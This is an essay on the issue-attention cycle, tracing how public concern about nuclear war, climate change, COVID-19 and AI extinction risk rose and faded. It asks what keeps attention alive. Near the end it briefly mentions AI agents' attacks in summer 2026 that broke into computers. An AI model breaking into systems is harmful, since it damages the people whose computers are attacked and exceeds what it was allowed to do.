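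Gupta and Jenkins-Smith (2015) reviewed the studies that directly tested Downs's ideas. Critics have complained that he described too many stages and ignored how one issue can draw attention to or away from another. They have also said that he neglected how new institutions can sustain attention, which seems a little unfair, since he expected those institutions to survive.

The height of a peak says little about what remains afterwards. If attention starts at B, peaks at P and settles at L, the share of the rise that lasts is

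(L − B) ÷ (P − B)

Suppose searches for a term rise from 2 to 100 on Google's scale and then settle at 6. Only 4% of the rise has lasted, but people search for the term three times as often as before, so a journalist could truthfully report either that interest had collapsed or that it had tripled.

### Nuclear war

Americans have become alarmed about nuclear weapons and then lost interest at least twice. In the 1950s, hydrogen bomb tests spread radioactive fallout. Radioactive rain fell on Chicago in 1955, and by 1959 strontium-90, which collects in bones, had begun to appear in wheat and milk. The historian Paul Boyer describes the nationwide scare and the apathy that followed after 1963 in *From Activism to Apathy*.

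In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground, which reduced the fallout. But the number of warheads in the world kept growing until the mid-1980s. People seem to have lost interest in the danger of nuclear weapons once fallout no longer affected their food, although the Vietnam War also gave them something else to worry about.

Fear rose again under President Reagan. *The SDI: A Further Challenge for the US Anti-Nuclear Movement* attributes this to his hostile speeches about the Soviet Union, his arms build-up and his remark in October 1981 that a limited nuclear war was possible. Campaigners already had a proposal, the "freeze", which the defence researcher Randall Forsberg had suggested in December 1979. Both superpowers would stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons.

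The idea of a nuclear freeze spread quickly, according to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings voted for a freeze. That June, nearly a million people attended a rally in New York, and in the autumn voters approved the freeze in nine of the ten states where it was on the ballot. Support averaged 72% across five polls in 1983, almost the same as the year before.

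Media coverage then fell rapidly, and the movement faded from public view in the late 1980s. Wittner also blames defeats, including a lost Senate vote and Reagan's re-election in 1984. The Nation's *Remembering June 12* suggests that the movement declined partly because it had succeeded. Support for higher military spending fell from 61% in 1981 to 16% in 1985, and Reagan returned to arms talks. In March 1983 he had also proposed a defence against missiles, the kind of technical solution that Downs thought appealed to Americans.

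More publicity did not revive Americans' fear of nuclear war. Powell (2023), in *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, reports that their expectation of nuclear war peaked in 1982. In October 1983, the astronomer Carl Sagan warned in *Parade*, a magazine with 80 million readers, that smoke and dust from a nuclear war could freeze the planet. Three weeks later, 100 million people watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack. Nuclear war still seemed no closer to people than before, though the film may have slowed the decline in fear.

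Powell also describes a study of American high school seniors between 1975 and 1984 that distinguished worry about nuclear war from despair, the belief that such a war was likely and that humanity probably wouldn't survive. Students who worried often were more interested in government and more inclined to take part in politics, while those who despaired were less so. Despair may have caused the lack of interest, or unhappy teenagers may have been prone to both. The possibility that despair was the cause gives people who warn of extinction from AI another reason to say what could prevent it.

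The movement left behind an organisation, Peace Action, and perhaps some treaties. Wittner credits the campaign with much of the arms control that followed, but he sympathises with it, and Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985 could explain much of the same change. Public attention didn't last. *An Unthinkable Problem from a Bygone Era* (FrameWorks Institute, 2016) is a report on how to get Americans interested in nuclear risk again.

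Worry about nuclear war can return quickly. In November 2022, nine months after Russia invaded Ukraine, 69% of US adults said they were extremely or somewhat concerned about a nuclear war within five years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. This was the highest figure since the survey began in 2018.

### Climate change

Interest in climate change has peaked several times. Guber (2020), in *High Hopes and Bitter Disappointment*, attributes much of the 2007 peak to *An Inconvenient Truth*, a low-budget documentary of a slide show by former vice president Al Gore. Gore shared that year's Nobel Peace Prize with the UN's climate scientists.

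The recession that followed seems to have weakened public support for action. In 2000, when Gallup asked whether the environment or economic growth should come first, 70% chose the environment and 23% chose growth, according to The New Republic's *The Ungreening of America*. In March 2009, 42% chose the environment and 51% the economy, the first majority for the economy in Gallup's polling. *The Environment* (Drutman, 2011) reports that by April 2011, 36% chose the environment and 54% the economy. The environment also ranked last among 15 issues for Congress and the president to deal with, and 24% of Americans called it extremely important.

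The recession can't be the only cause. The American economy began to grow again in mid-2009, though unemployment stayed high, and public concern about the environment kept falling. The New Republic also considers whether the Republican Party's move to the right changed its supporters' views.

Whether attention has settled at a higher level depends on the measure. *Media coverage of sustainable development issues* (Barkemeyer and Holt, 2011) found that coverage of sustainability rose clearly over two decades in a sample of 112 newspapers worldwide. *Searching for Solutions that Stick* (2012) found that US media attention to climate change fell between 2007 and 2011. Both can be true, because a long rise can include several years of decline.

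American voters again ranked climate change last in Gallup's October 2026 survey, so 15 more years of coverage evidently didn't make it a leading issue. By then the parties disagreed much more about the importance of climate change than about the importance of AI.

### COVID-19

COVID-19 is a harder case for Downs, because almost everyone was at risk. Pundit's *Up and Down with COVID-19* applies his stages to the pandemic. In it, a New Zealand epidemiologist says he had spent years "preaching to empty halls" about the need to prepare. Then the virus spread and governments closed schools and offices. Google searches for "coronavirus" peaked in March 2020 and had fallen by more than half by May, although the deadliest months in the United States did not come until the winter of 2020–21.

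People may have grown tired of the subject, but they also had less to look up. By May most of them knew the symptoms and the local rules, and could follow those rules carefully without searching again. A fall in searches is therefore a poor measure of lost concern, because it can also mean that people have learned what they needed.

The pandemic led to institutions and agreements that outlasted public attention, as Downs would have expected. World Health Organization members adopted an agreement on preparing for the next pandemic in May 2025, long after most people had stopped following the subject.

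### AI after spring 2023

By the end of 2023, searches about existential risk from AI had fallen back towards their earlier level, though the published chart doesn't show what share of the rise lasted. Search interest faded over months, whereas the nuclear freeze campaign kept growing for about three years, possibly because people could vote on a freeze in their own towns, while the open letters of 2023 gave most readers nothing to do.

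Press coverage seems to have followed a similar course. According to Techdirt, *Time* put "The End of Humanity" on its cover in June 2023, and Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours declared that fears of extinction had "largely won the public debate". By 2026 the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy was asking why people had stopped talking about an AI apocalypse. Measuring how fast the coverage fell would require monthly counts of articles.

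The share of Prolific participants who named AI, unprompted, as a likely cause of extinction showed no clear rise in the year after the 2023 surge in attention. The larger increases came long after the surge had ended.

Its effect on governments lasted longer. In October 2023 President Biden issued an order on AI safety, and in November the British government held an international summit and announced an institute to test advanced models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the British institute survived. Geoffrey Irving had been the institute's chief scientist, which helped to make him credible when he and other experts warned of extinction in 2026, during the next surge of attention.

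### AI after September 2026

It is unclear how much of the public interest in September 2026 lasted until December, because no one seems to have published figures that track the same searches through the autumn. Polls in October still found widespread alarm, but so had polls before September.

Other issues were competing for attention by then, including the economy and the war with Iran. AI played a part in the November election mainly through data centres. Downs expected something like this when he wrote that parts of a fading problem may become attached to the one that replaced it.

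Asking the Existential Risk Observatory's survey question again could show whether more people are aware of the danger than before September. The latest survey was in August, before Jacob Coxon's post, and the samples are so small that a rise of less than about eight percentage points would be hard to distinguish from chance. Wikipedia page views could show how much of the information seeking lasted.

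### What makes attention last?

Party conflict has the best evidence, although most of it comes from Denmark. After 1982 a centre-right minority coalition governed there with the support of a small party, the Social Liberals, who backed it on the economy but sided with the opposition on the environment. The opposition Social Democrats could therefore defeat the government on environmental issues, so they had a reason to keep raising those issues. When fish died in oxygen-depleted coastal waters in autumn 1986 and people blamed intensive farming, the parties were ready to fight over it. When climate change became important in the 1990s, it became part of their existing dispute over the environment.

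From 1990 on, the environment's share of politicians' attention was 1.6 percentage points higher in Denmark than in the United States. Green-Pedersen and Wolfe attribute this to the greater role of parties in Danish politics. The American surges in attention came from presidents and Congress competing to look green, and faded when that competition faded. But a comparison of two countries can't rule out other causes, and time spent in debates isn't quite the same measure as the number of hearings.

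Party conflict over AI is still a conjecture, though the gap between the parties' voters in 2026 could be the start of it. A lasting conflict would keep AI in the news, but it could also make new laws harder to pass. The US Congress passed few environmental laws when attention was low and the parties were deadlocked, but it also repealed few.

Visible personal effects clearly attract attention, but the attention may end when the effects do. The fallout scare is the best example, because public attention faded after the test ban treaty reduced the strontium in milk, even though the missiles remained. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that seven in ten Americans opposed a data centre near them, 48% strongly. Much of that opposition may also fade if companies build data centres in remote places and pay for the power they use. Job losses would be harder to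 hide. They would probably keep people interested in AI, but perhaps only in its effect on work.

Organised groups can turn worry into a large movement, as the freeze campaign did, and can keep a smaller number of people active after the public loses interest, as Peace Action has. But the freeze campaign doesn't show that they can hold the public's attention, because coverage collapsed while hundreds of city councils and about seven in ten Americans supported it. AI safety groups are much smaller than that movement was.

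The evidence that repeated incidents raise public attention is weaker than one might expect. News of environmental disasters such as the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India and the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill reached both Denmark and the United States, but attention surged about three years earlier in Denmark. The American hearings of 1988 to 1992 also covered many subjects, including coastal water pollution (20% of hearings) and species and forests (19%), so a single accident can't explain the American surge.

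How long the public pays attention when a technology goes wrong may depend as much on press coverage as on what happened. Nisbet and Huge (2006) studied 25 years of coverage of genetically modified plants in *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*, and asked why the subject had caused so little controversy in the United States compared with other countries. They thought this was partly because of which kind of journalist covered the story. People will probably forget an AI accident sooner if a technology reporter treats it as a software fault than if a political reporter treats it as a failure of government.

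The AI agents' attacks in the summer of 2026 may have helped raise unprompted awareness by August. But the previous survey was in December 2025, so the rise could have come before the attacks. Further incidents could keep people alert or get them used to AI systems breaking into computers.

Regular official reporting is the least tested of the five. *One Voice Among Many* provides the closest evidence. It examined how US Supreme Court decisions affected media coverage between 1947 and 1992. Four decisions, on school desegregation, flag-burning, religious instruction and school prayer, were followed by long-term changes in attention. The comparison is limited because court decisions change what people are allowed to do, which reports usually don't.

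The UN's climate reports attract coverage when they come out, but they don't necessarily raise attention between releases. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has published its Doomsday Clock, its estimate of how close the world is to catastrophe, since 1947, yet public interest in nuclear weapons fell sharply after the Cold War. An annual government report on dangerous AI incidents would give journalists a reason to return to the subject, but it might hold attention only if it had consequences, such as a company losing permission to release a model.
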